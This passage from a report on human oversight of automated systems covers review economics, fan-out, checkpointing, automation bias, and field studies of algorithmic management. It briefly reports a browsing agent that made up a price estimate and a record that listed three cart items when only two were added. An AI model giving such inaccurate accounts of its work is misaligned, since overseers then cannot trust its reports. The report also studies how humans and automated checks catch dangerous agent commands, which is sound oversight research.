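| Where the expected loss is lowest, if sending a wrong demand costs 90 and rejecting a sound one costs 10 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Where the total number of mistakes is lowest | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The manager in every row is equally able to tell wrong demands from sound ones. A manager who wants only to be right as often as possible will approve nearly everything and catch about 17 percent of the wrong demands. If half the demands were wrong, a manager with the same aim would use the halfway threshold and catch 84 percent. Even a manager who weighs the losses perfectly catches only 56 percent, because catching more would mean rejecting too many sound demands.

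Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback on their accuracy after each trial, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. An invoice manager rarely gets such prompt feedback, so the shift may be smaller at work than in these laboratory studies.

Inattention may also explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of trials for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether participants had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity did little to improve their predictions of misses. They conclude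 that mind wandering explains much of the effect of rarity, but probably not all of it.

This result is compatible with the meta-analysis, since feedback raises people's thresholds and Dewis and colleagues gave none. Both concern visual search, though, and reading a contract may be different.

Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets made up 10 percent of cases and individuals missed more than half of the targets. The arithmetic of majority votes explains why. If three independent reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, the majority misses about 22 percent, but if each misses 60 percent, the majority misses about 65 percent. Letting any one reviewer stop a demand would cut that 65 percent to about 22 percent,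 but it would also stop more demands that are sound.

### When asking a fallible reviewer is worthwhile

In the worked example of Horvitz's rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing, the manager always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the manager stops only a share c of wrong demands. If p is still the chance that a demand is justified and the losses are the same as before, the average loss is 10p from doing nothing and 90(1 − p) from acting. The average loss from asking rises from 3 to 3 + (1 − c) × 90(1 − p).

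At p = 0.95, acting costs 4.5 and asking costs 3 + (1 − c) × 4.5, where c is the share of wrong demands the manager catches. Asking costs less only if c is greater than two thirds (3/4.5). If the manager catches half the wrong demands, asking costs 5.25, so the company would do better to send the demands without review.

The required catch rate changes with p, because the best alternative to asking changes too.

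| p | Best choice without asking, and its cost | Catch rate needed to make asking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Do nothing, 6 | Above 92% |
| 0.80 | Do nothing, 8 | Above 72% |
| 0.90 | Either, 9 | Above 33% |
| 0.95 | Act, 4.5 | Above 67% |
| 0.98 | Act, 1.8 | Even 100% is not enough |

A weak reviewer is most useful around p = 0.90, where acting and doing nothing are equally bad. More doubtful cases, such as those at p = 0.60, need a very good manager, because four in ten of those demands are wrong and each one the manager misses causes a loss of 90. If the reviewer is weak, dropping these cases is safer.

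The bottom row also applies to the company's average case, since 2 percent of its demands are wrong. If every case had p = 0.98, reviewing them all would cost more than it saved, even if the manager made no mistakes. Review makes sense only if the software can separate doubtful cases from safe ones, or if a wrong demand costs more than 90.

Like the earlier rule, these results assume accurate probabilities and a fixed cost per question. They also assume that the catch rate is the same for every kind of case and that the manager never rejects a sound demand. A wrong demand is assumed to cause the same loss whether the manager approves it or the software sends it alone, and no loss if the manager stops it. The required catch rate is higher if the manager sometimes rejects sound demands. At p = 0.95, it rises from 67 to 77 percent if the manager rejects 5 percent of them.

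Better software weakens the case for review because there are fewer errors to catch and the manager probably catches a smaller share of them when they are rare.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Sometimes a person supervises several machines that each work for a while and then need attention. Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a formula for it in 2003:

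fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person spends on it before leaving it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich use a broader measure of effort instead of interaction time. If an AI agent can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise (18 + 2)/2 = 10 such agents.

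A year later, in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood simplified the formula to the time a robot is active divided by the interaction time. A car is active only while somebody drives it, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that runs for 30 days after one day of setup has a fan-out of 30.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. In one test, eight people raced for prizes with 18 robots available. On average they kept 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a short way ahead. All three types had the same controls, so the formula implies each should need about the same attention, and the results agreed. With fewer obstacles, the number of planning robots kept moving rose to 9.09.

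The formula worked less well when the screen was small and required scrolling, and when the robots were very fast. Attention per robot also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and remember what it was doing. If nothing spaces out the requests, they can bunch together, and some agents have to wait. The supervisor with ten agents in the earlier example has no spare time to clear such a backlog.

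Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can manage. The time a robot can work alone sets an upper limit on fan-out, but people also act on how long they think it can work alone. If the agent can work alone for 18 minutes but the supervisor trusts it for only 8, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.

Fan-out is also a poor measure of whether the work is right. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active while it was moving, and Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot can move quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent drafting a demand to the wrong supplier would look as busy as one writing to the right supplier. With hundreds of agents, a person can't supervise each one in detail, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the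 problem becomes deciding which ones deserve scrutiny.

### When to check a long task

A person supervising a single agent still has to decide how often to check it. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole task succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Checking every step takes too long, but an error found only at the end can mean redoing most of the work.

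In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Most checked the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time. It assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up:

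- the time to check the result at that point
- the chance that every step so far is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step that could contain the first error, the chance of that error multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task

The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backward, so the best plan for the later steps is already known when it reaches the earlier ones.

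Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. An agent makes an error in step 2 of 10. With a single check at the end, the user spends 10 seconds checking and 6 finding the error, then waits 90 seconds while the agent redoes nine steps. A final check takes another 10 seconds, for a total of 116. With an extra check after step 5, the agent has to redo only four steps, and the total falls to 66 seconds. Both totals leave out the time to explain the correction. If the agent makes no errors, the extra check wastes 10 seconds.

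The model schedules checks close together around the steps most likely to fail and further apart when checking takes longer. For a 16-step task, it schedules a check after nearly every step if each step has a 70 percent chance of success, but only one check, at the end, if the chance is 99 percent.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with checks during the work and with a single check at the end. Checks during the work cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 percent on tasks with early errors and about 2 percent on tasks with errors in the middle, but added 4.5 percent on tasks with late errors.

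The test probably overstates the average time saved. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none. Extra checks only add time to those runs.

The model also assumes that a check always catches an existing error, but participants missed one in 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents. A missed error is especially damaging because the model treats every step before a passed check as correct and excludes it from later checks. The model accounts only for time, so a step that sends a demand to a supplier gets no extra protection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions.

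The participants also knew what each task was for and what a correct result looked like. A clerk who takes a machine-started case from a queue has to find this out first, and the model does not include the time this takes.

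## Experiments on people who judge machine actions

The catch rate in the models above is an assumption, but experimenters can measure a catch rate by planting errors and counting how many people find. Much of the early work used simulated cockpits, while recent experiments use AI agents that write code or search the web.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A manager who follows a wrong prompt and approves a demand that the contract doesn't support makes a commission error. Missing an overcharge because the software opened no case is an omission error.

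In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever they passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

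Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students with the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

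The aid still improved the total score. Subtracting Skitka's averages from one another shows where the gain came from.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and took away about 6 on the 12 bad events. If a mistake on a bad event did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. A company that counts only its total correct decisions would miss this. The invoice company has particular reason to look beyond the total, because a wrong demand costs it nine times as much as a missed overcharge.

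Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students that they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error didn't reduce omissions, but students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

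The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment tested busy colleagues. A second manager with their own queue would be in much the same position. The result also gives the invoice company little reason to expect that a line on the approval screen asking the manager to check carefully would help much.

### Pilots and radiologists

Unlike students in a laboratory, professional pilots have work habits that may protect them from mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in flight scenarios and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back over their data, and careful pilots may just be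 more likely to feel accountable. The experiment suggests that a company may not improve checking by putting a manager's name on each approval.

Pilots in the same experiment were also likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had never appeared. A manager who sincerely reports comparing an invoice with the contract might be making the same mistake, so an experimenter who wants to know what people checked has to record it at the time.

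Experience does not consistently protect people from relying too much on machines. In an experiment with mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI system reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. But one study of pilots found that the more experienced ones were more likely to make errors of omission.

### When the machine stops working

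Other experiments examine what happens when automation fails and people have to take over. They often measure situation awareness, which is how well someone knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. They took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

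The control-task experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* separated deciding what to do from carrying it out. Automating execution helped people while the automation worked, but when it failed, people who had stopped carrying out the task themselves recovered less well.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, on which +1 would mean that performance always rose with more automation and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, and −0.29 for situation awareness, though the situation awareness results varied a good deal between experiments.

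The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although only two of the six seem to have measured the latter. At the invoice company, software that puts the invoice beside the contract and highlights the price difference is still analysing, but it has chosen an action once it drafts a demand. A company worried about software outages would do well to have the manager decide what to do about at least some of the highlighted differences.

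In this meta-analysis, "breakdown" means that the automation stopped completely and people had to do its work by hand. The findings therefore apply best to clerks who might one day have to look for overcharges on their own. The manager's daily problem is closer to the one Skitka's students had, because a wrong draft looks just like a right one, whereas everyone at the invoice company would notice if no cases arrived one morning.

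### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people answering these requests with an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

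The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, the testers and the check both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
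| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the tester and the check, and stopped a command whenever either flagged it, it would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The check alone stops 89.0 percent, so having a person also review every prompt adds about half a percentage point.

This is less than one would expect from two independent reviewers. If the testers had caught the same share of the 116 commands that the check missed as they did of all commands, they would have caught about 16, but they caught 6, or 5 percent. Chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers made most of the same mistakes as the check and many others.

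However, the experiment measured only missed dangerous commands, not false alarms. A check that blocked every command would miss nothing dangerous, but it would be useless. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check, so they could differ in how readily they flag commands as well as in how well they recognise dangerous ones.

At the costs in the invoice example, interrupting a manager with a catch rate of 13.6 percent would never be worthwhile, because even the most favourable case required a catch rate of one third. But deleting a company's database does much more harm than offending a supplier, and when the potential loss is that large, interrupting even a poor reviewer can be worthwhile.

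### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The design of the experiment matters much more than chance, which could move the testers' catch rate by only about two percentage points in either direction.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an obvious interest in a large gap. It published the result a week before it began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. If the planted commands came mainly from categories the check was built to block, 89 percent overstates how well it would handle danger in general. The check also considers whether an action fits the user's request, and a planted command may fit unusually badly, so harm that grows naturally out of a task could be harder to catch. Anthropic recorded the human testers' approvals, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the testers' job easier.

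The testers' catch rate was probably lower than it would have been on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment and didn't know what an ordinary command looked like there. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and they had not spent the previous six months clicking "approve" on the same kind of prompt. Developers approve 97 percent of these prompts in ordinary use, which suggests that many of them approve out of habit.

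Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so nobody could become more careful after a mistake, as a developer might at work. But a developer may also go weeks without seeing a dangerous prompt, which could make the catch rate at work lower than in the experiment.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who weren't reading closely from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the planted command's position or how many testers were in each group. Planting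 several dangerous commands in each session could separate fatigue from this selection effect.

Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. If developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the check. The claim that a person adds almost nothing is less certain, because it is based on six commands. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands that the check missed would raise the combined total to 94.5 percent, so a company might still gain from having a few attentive people review only the commands that the check marks as uncertain.

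### Reading the record of a finished task

The testers judged one command at a time. People who leave an agent running and come back later have to judge a whole series of steps, and they depend on the agent's record to do so. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

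In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the record listed three items as added to a shopping cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the record.

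Participants complained that there was too much to read, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter presentations and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

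When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. Each presentation had its own set of tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan can still contain a wrong price, which was easy to overlook in the flowchart even though the plan itself was easy to see.

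For the third study, the researchers built a new version of the record around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the standard record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a browser and had about five minutes for each answer.

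Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. Readers can work out from the published averages where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Standard record | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

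Participants did not catch more errors with the new version, but they caught them about 40 seconds sooner and stopped rejecting good answers. They were also more confident when they missed an error. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

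Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's account, so participants saw a green check mark beside any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met. An invoice manager could be misled in the same way by a mark next to "price compared with contract" if the software had used last year's contract. Such a mark is another output from the machine, but it is easy to read as a sign that somebody has checked the output.

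Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and in the second study two of them used the assumptions to find errors. The invoice company's software could similarly show a line such as "assumes no price change since January". The buyer who agreed to a higher price by phone in March would recognise the problem at once, but the manager might not. This is a reason to consider who receives the case as well as how the software presents it.

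### Why the catch rates differ

These experiments produced very different catch rates, and they also gave people very different jobs.

| Experiment | How common the errors were | What participants knew | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, wrong instructions in the first experiment | 6 in 100 events | The aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right | 35% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 1 prompt per session | Someone was evaluating them, for an unstated purpose | 14% |
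| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Half of the answers | Their job was to decide whether each answer was right | 54% |

People caught the largest share of problems when half of the answers were wrong and judging them was the whole task, and the smallest share when a single dangerous item interrupted other work. This is consistent with the visual search experiments on rare targets, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to show what caused the difference. For example, participants in the third study spent nearly four minutes on each answer, far longer than developers spend on a permission prompt.

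In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people working with commercial agents seldom missed an error. However, supervising the agent was their only task, while the aquarium shoppers were running three tasks at once.

The invoice manager has under a minute per case and few errors to find, which is closer to the conditions in the coding session than to those in the third study. A company that has not measured its own manager's catch rate should therefore probably plan for a rate well below 50 percent. It could measure the rate cheaply by planting a few wrong demands each week and holding back any that the manager approves.

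Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If either the tester or the check can block a command, adding a reviewer can't lower the catch rate, but it does lead to more false alarms.

### Stakes, expertise and habit

Participants in an experiment lose nothing by approving a bad command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, who had neither money nor a job at risk. Real stakes should make people more careful, but they also bring deadlines. A manager who holds up 400 demands to read each one properly may have to explain the delay, while nobody notices an approval that happened to be right.

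Expertise is difficult to reproduce in experiments because experts are expensive. In the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 of the 18 experiments used students. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment knew how to code but didn't know the project they were working on, and knowing the project may be what allows people to recognize an unusual command.

Experimenters also need to know the right answer, so they tend to choose tasks in which participants can find it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, with the original tables in front of them. The task closely resembles comparing an invoice with an up-to-date contract. It doesn't test whether a reviewer would think to ask about an undocumented agreement.

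Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told participants in their second and third studies to imagine that they had requested the tasks themselves. People reviewing a case that software opened have no request of their own to remember, so the catch rates in these studies may be higher than they would be for machine-started work.

The largest gap in these experiments is the effect of habit. The volunteers who tested the four approval screens made 12 decisions each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants followed an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 15 minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was lowest after 50 prompts, and both of the shorter experiments ended well before that point. The invoice manager reaches 50 prompts in 45 minutes, and does so again the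 next day.

Longer experiments would help with habit, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings from simple systems can be applied to complex ones at all. They accept that the 2014 meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably, but they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on the latter. They would rather study complex workplaces and draw design principles from what people do there.

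## Field studies of people who take tasks from machines

Warehouses, delivery services and retail chains have used software to hand out tasks for years, so researchers can study executors in their real jobs for weeks at a time. The clerk at the invoice company who works through a queue of suppliers to phone is in a similar position. Most of these studies measure speed, profit or attitudes, which are imperfect guides to oversight. For example, a worker may be fast because the tasks are good or because nobody questions them.

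### How software hands out work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers used to do, such as assigning and tracking work. In meal delivery, the software forecasts how many orders a district will produce. When an order arrives, the software matches it with a courier, sequences the courier's stops and sets a time for each. It then scores the courier on measures such as lateness and customer ratings, and the score can affect what work the courier gets next. Ride-hailing apps do much the same with passengers. A warehouse system forecasts the day's volume, groups orders into lists and times the workers who collect the goods.

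*When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes delivery platforms that hold vast amounts of data on couriers but give them minimal instructions and no view of the system as a whole. A courier can see that a restaurant is running late, but not whether the app has sent five other couriers there.

Most deliveries start with a customer's order, so a person still decides that a meal should be sent. In stock control, software often makes that decision too, by calculating that a shelf will soon be empty and recommending an order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers departed from these recommendations on both timing and quantity. They kept postponing recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended nothing. The researchers point to behavioural biases, though some managers may have known about something the system had no record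 of, such as a local festival.

### The same list from a machine or a person

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested whether getting tasks from an algorithm matters to workers. They ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China, where pickers walk between shelves collecting ordered goods. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, 50 workers took part, each picking list had about 20 items, and pickers earned an hourly wage.

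In one experiment, half of the workers scanned a bar code to get their next list. The other half got theirs from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm, according to the Olin Blog of Washington University's business school. Software assigned all the work, and the experiment varied only who appeared to assign it.

Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference. They also picked 17.9 percent faster, or 15.6 percent faster after adjusting for differences in the workers, the time of day and the lists. The gain was largest among workers who cared most about fairness. Goodwill is a plausible explanation, since faster picking did not raise anyone's pay. Workers may have believed that a machine would not save the easy lists for friends, as a person could.

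The sample is effectively smaller than 4,486 lists, because each worker contributed about 90 of them and whatever makes a worker fast affects all 90. The similar results from a second field experiment with different workers are more reassuring than the number of lists.

The experiment also had no group that kept the old routine, in which pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table. The algorithm may have made one group faster, or the new human distributor may have made the other slower, so a company that replaced the pile with software could not count on a gain of 16 percent.

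McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes the effect to workers' belief that the algorithm is fair, whether or not it is fairer. That is good for productivity but less clearly good for oversight, because workers who trust the source of their tasks may have less reason to ask whether the tasks make sense.

Other experiments on AI management have produced conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that studies reporting higher productivity tend to involve workers who value consistency, especially those who expect bias from a human boss. Its own experiment, set in a simulated workplace in the game Minecraft, found that workers managed by AI tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. If people accept worse terms from a machine, an employer can't treat a lack of complaints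 as proof that the assignments are fair.

Managers built from language models are newer, and there is little field evidence on them. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) asked workers and managers what they expected from "manager clone" agents, which would stand in for a manager. Participants wanted to hand over routine approvals, and one manager gave invoices as an example. One worker objected that agents still miss grey areas and unspoken intentions.

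A field experiment on a shrimp farm, registered as *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (2026), was planned for July to November 2026. Workers in both groups see the same AI forecast, and the main outcome is whether each pond's daily harvest matches the manager's instruction. This will measure obedience well, but it can't show whether the workers' judgment was good, because a worker who rightly refuses to harvest a pond will count as a deviation.

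### Packers who choose a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

The researchers distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes the packer has information the software lacks, such as that an item is bulkier than its listed dimensions, and has a better solution. Other times the prescribed arrangement is too fiddly, and the packer can't or won't follow it exactly. In both cases, the packer tends to use a larger box.

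Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Over two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned incoming orders to the old or the new algorithm, covering 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

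The new algorithm reduced disagreement partly by recommending a larger box from the start when packers were likely to reject the smaller one. Some packers would have managed with the smaller box, so the company probably used a few larger boxes it didn't need, a cost that packing time doesn't capture. Even so, the result suggests that overrides are useful data. If clerks at the invoice company keep closing cases against one supplier, the most likely explanation is a fault in the contract file, and correcting the file would do more good than telling clerks to close fewer cases.

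Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a second-hand newsletter account, describes managers who bypassed staffing software because it overreacted to brief slowdowns or pulled workers away from urgent areas. It also quotes an Amazon planning document that calls enforcement the company's "highest-leverage mechanism", so Amazon may be trying to make managers follow the software. The managers' complaints don't measure how well the software worked, and their own staffing decisions may have been worse.

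### When overrides make money

Two experiments at car-parts retailers measured the financial effect of merchants overriding plans drawn up by software. The merchants are partly judges, since they decide what a shop stocks, but the experiments show what people can add to such plans.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15 percent of stores and left the decision to its merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products.

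In the later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set stock levels. Profitability was on average 4.92 percent higher than with no human intervention, the opposite of the earlier experiment's average result.

The two experiments differ in more than the point at which people stepped in, because the earlier one covered only products that the tool had flagged for removal. They therefore don't establish that people should correct a machine's inputs and leave its decisions alone. In both experiments, people's changes helped with new products, which have little sales history for software to use. The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues shows that merchants in the later experiment cut the average squared forecast error for growing products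 from 5.98 to 2.35, while the error for established products stayed at about 2.25.

Merchants can know something useful, such as that a forecast is too low, and still make the forecast worse by correcting it too much. If the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120, raising the forecast to 130 cuts the error from 20 to 10, but raising it to 150 increases the error to 30.

The same logic applies across thousands of products. Let e be the software's error and h the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

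var(e) + var(h) + 2 × cov(e, h)

where the covariance, cov(e, h), is negative if merchants tend to push against the error. Every change adds var(h), so merchants reduce the variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half of var(h). In the experiment, var(h) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. Human judgment added 2,361 of noise and removed 4,130, a net improvement of about 1,770.

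This improvement was very uneven across products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross profit each had earned the year before. The merchants' changes raised profits for the top three tenths, lowered them for three of the lower tenths, and had no clear effect on the other four. The top tenth accounted for 66 percent of the total gain. If merchants had changed only the top three tenths, the company would have gained about 7 percent more than it did by letting them change everything, and they would have had far fewer forecasts to review. That estimate is somewhat high because it relies on choosing the best products after seeing the results.

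The 24 merchants did not pick out those products themselves. They changed forecasts for 82 percent of high-earning established products and 79 percent of low-earning ones. Telling them to override "where you can add value" would probably not have helped much, since they seem to have thought they could add value nearly everywhere.

Evidence from other companies is similar. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved accuracy, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce it. Optimism about sales may be part of the reason.

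The motive for an override also matters. According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. At the invoice company, a clerk might drop a case because the buyer mentioned a new price, which is local knowledge, or because the supplier is friendly with a director, which is pressure. The case would have the same status in the queue either way.

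### Help that nobody asked for

A machine can also start work on a task that a person is already doing. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested how people react to this in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. Participants imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that a helper had stepped in unasked. They then rated how willing they were to accept the help and how threatening it was, the latter using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

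In the first experiment, with 761 people, the helper was either a colleague or ChatGPT. The second, with 571 people, used an AI add-on for PowerPoint and distinguished offering help, where the add-on waited for the user to accept, from providing it, where the add-on had already drafted the slides.

| Helper | How the help came about | Average threat | Average willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
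| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
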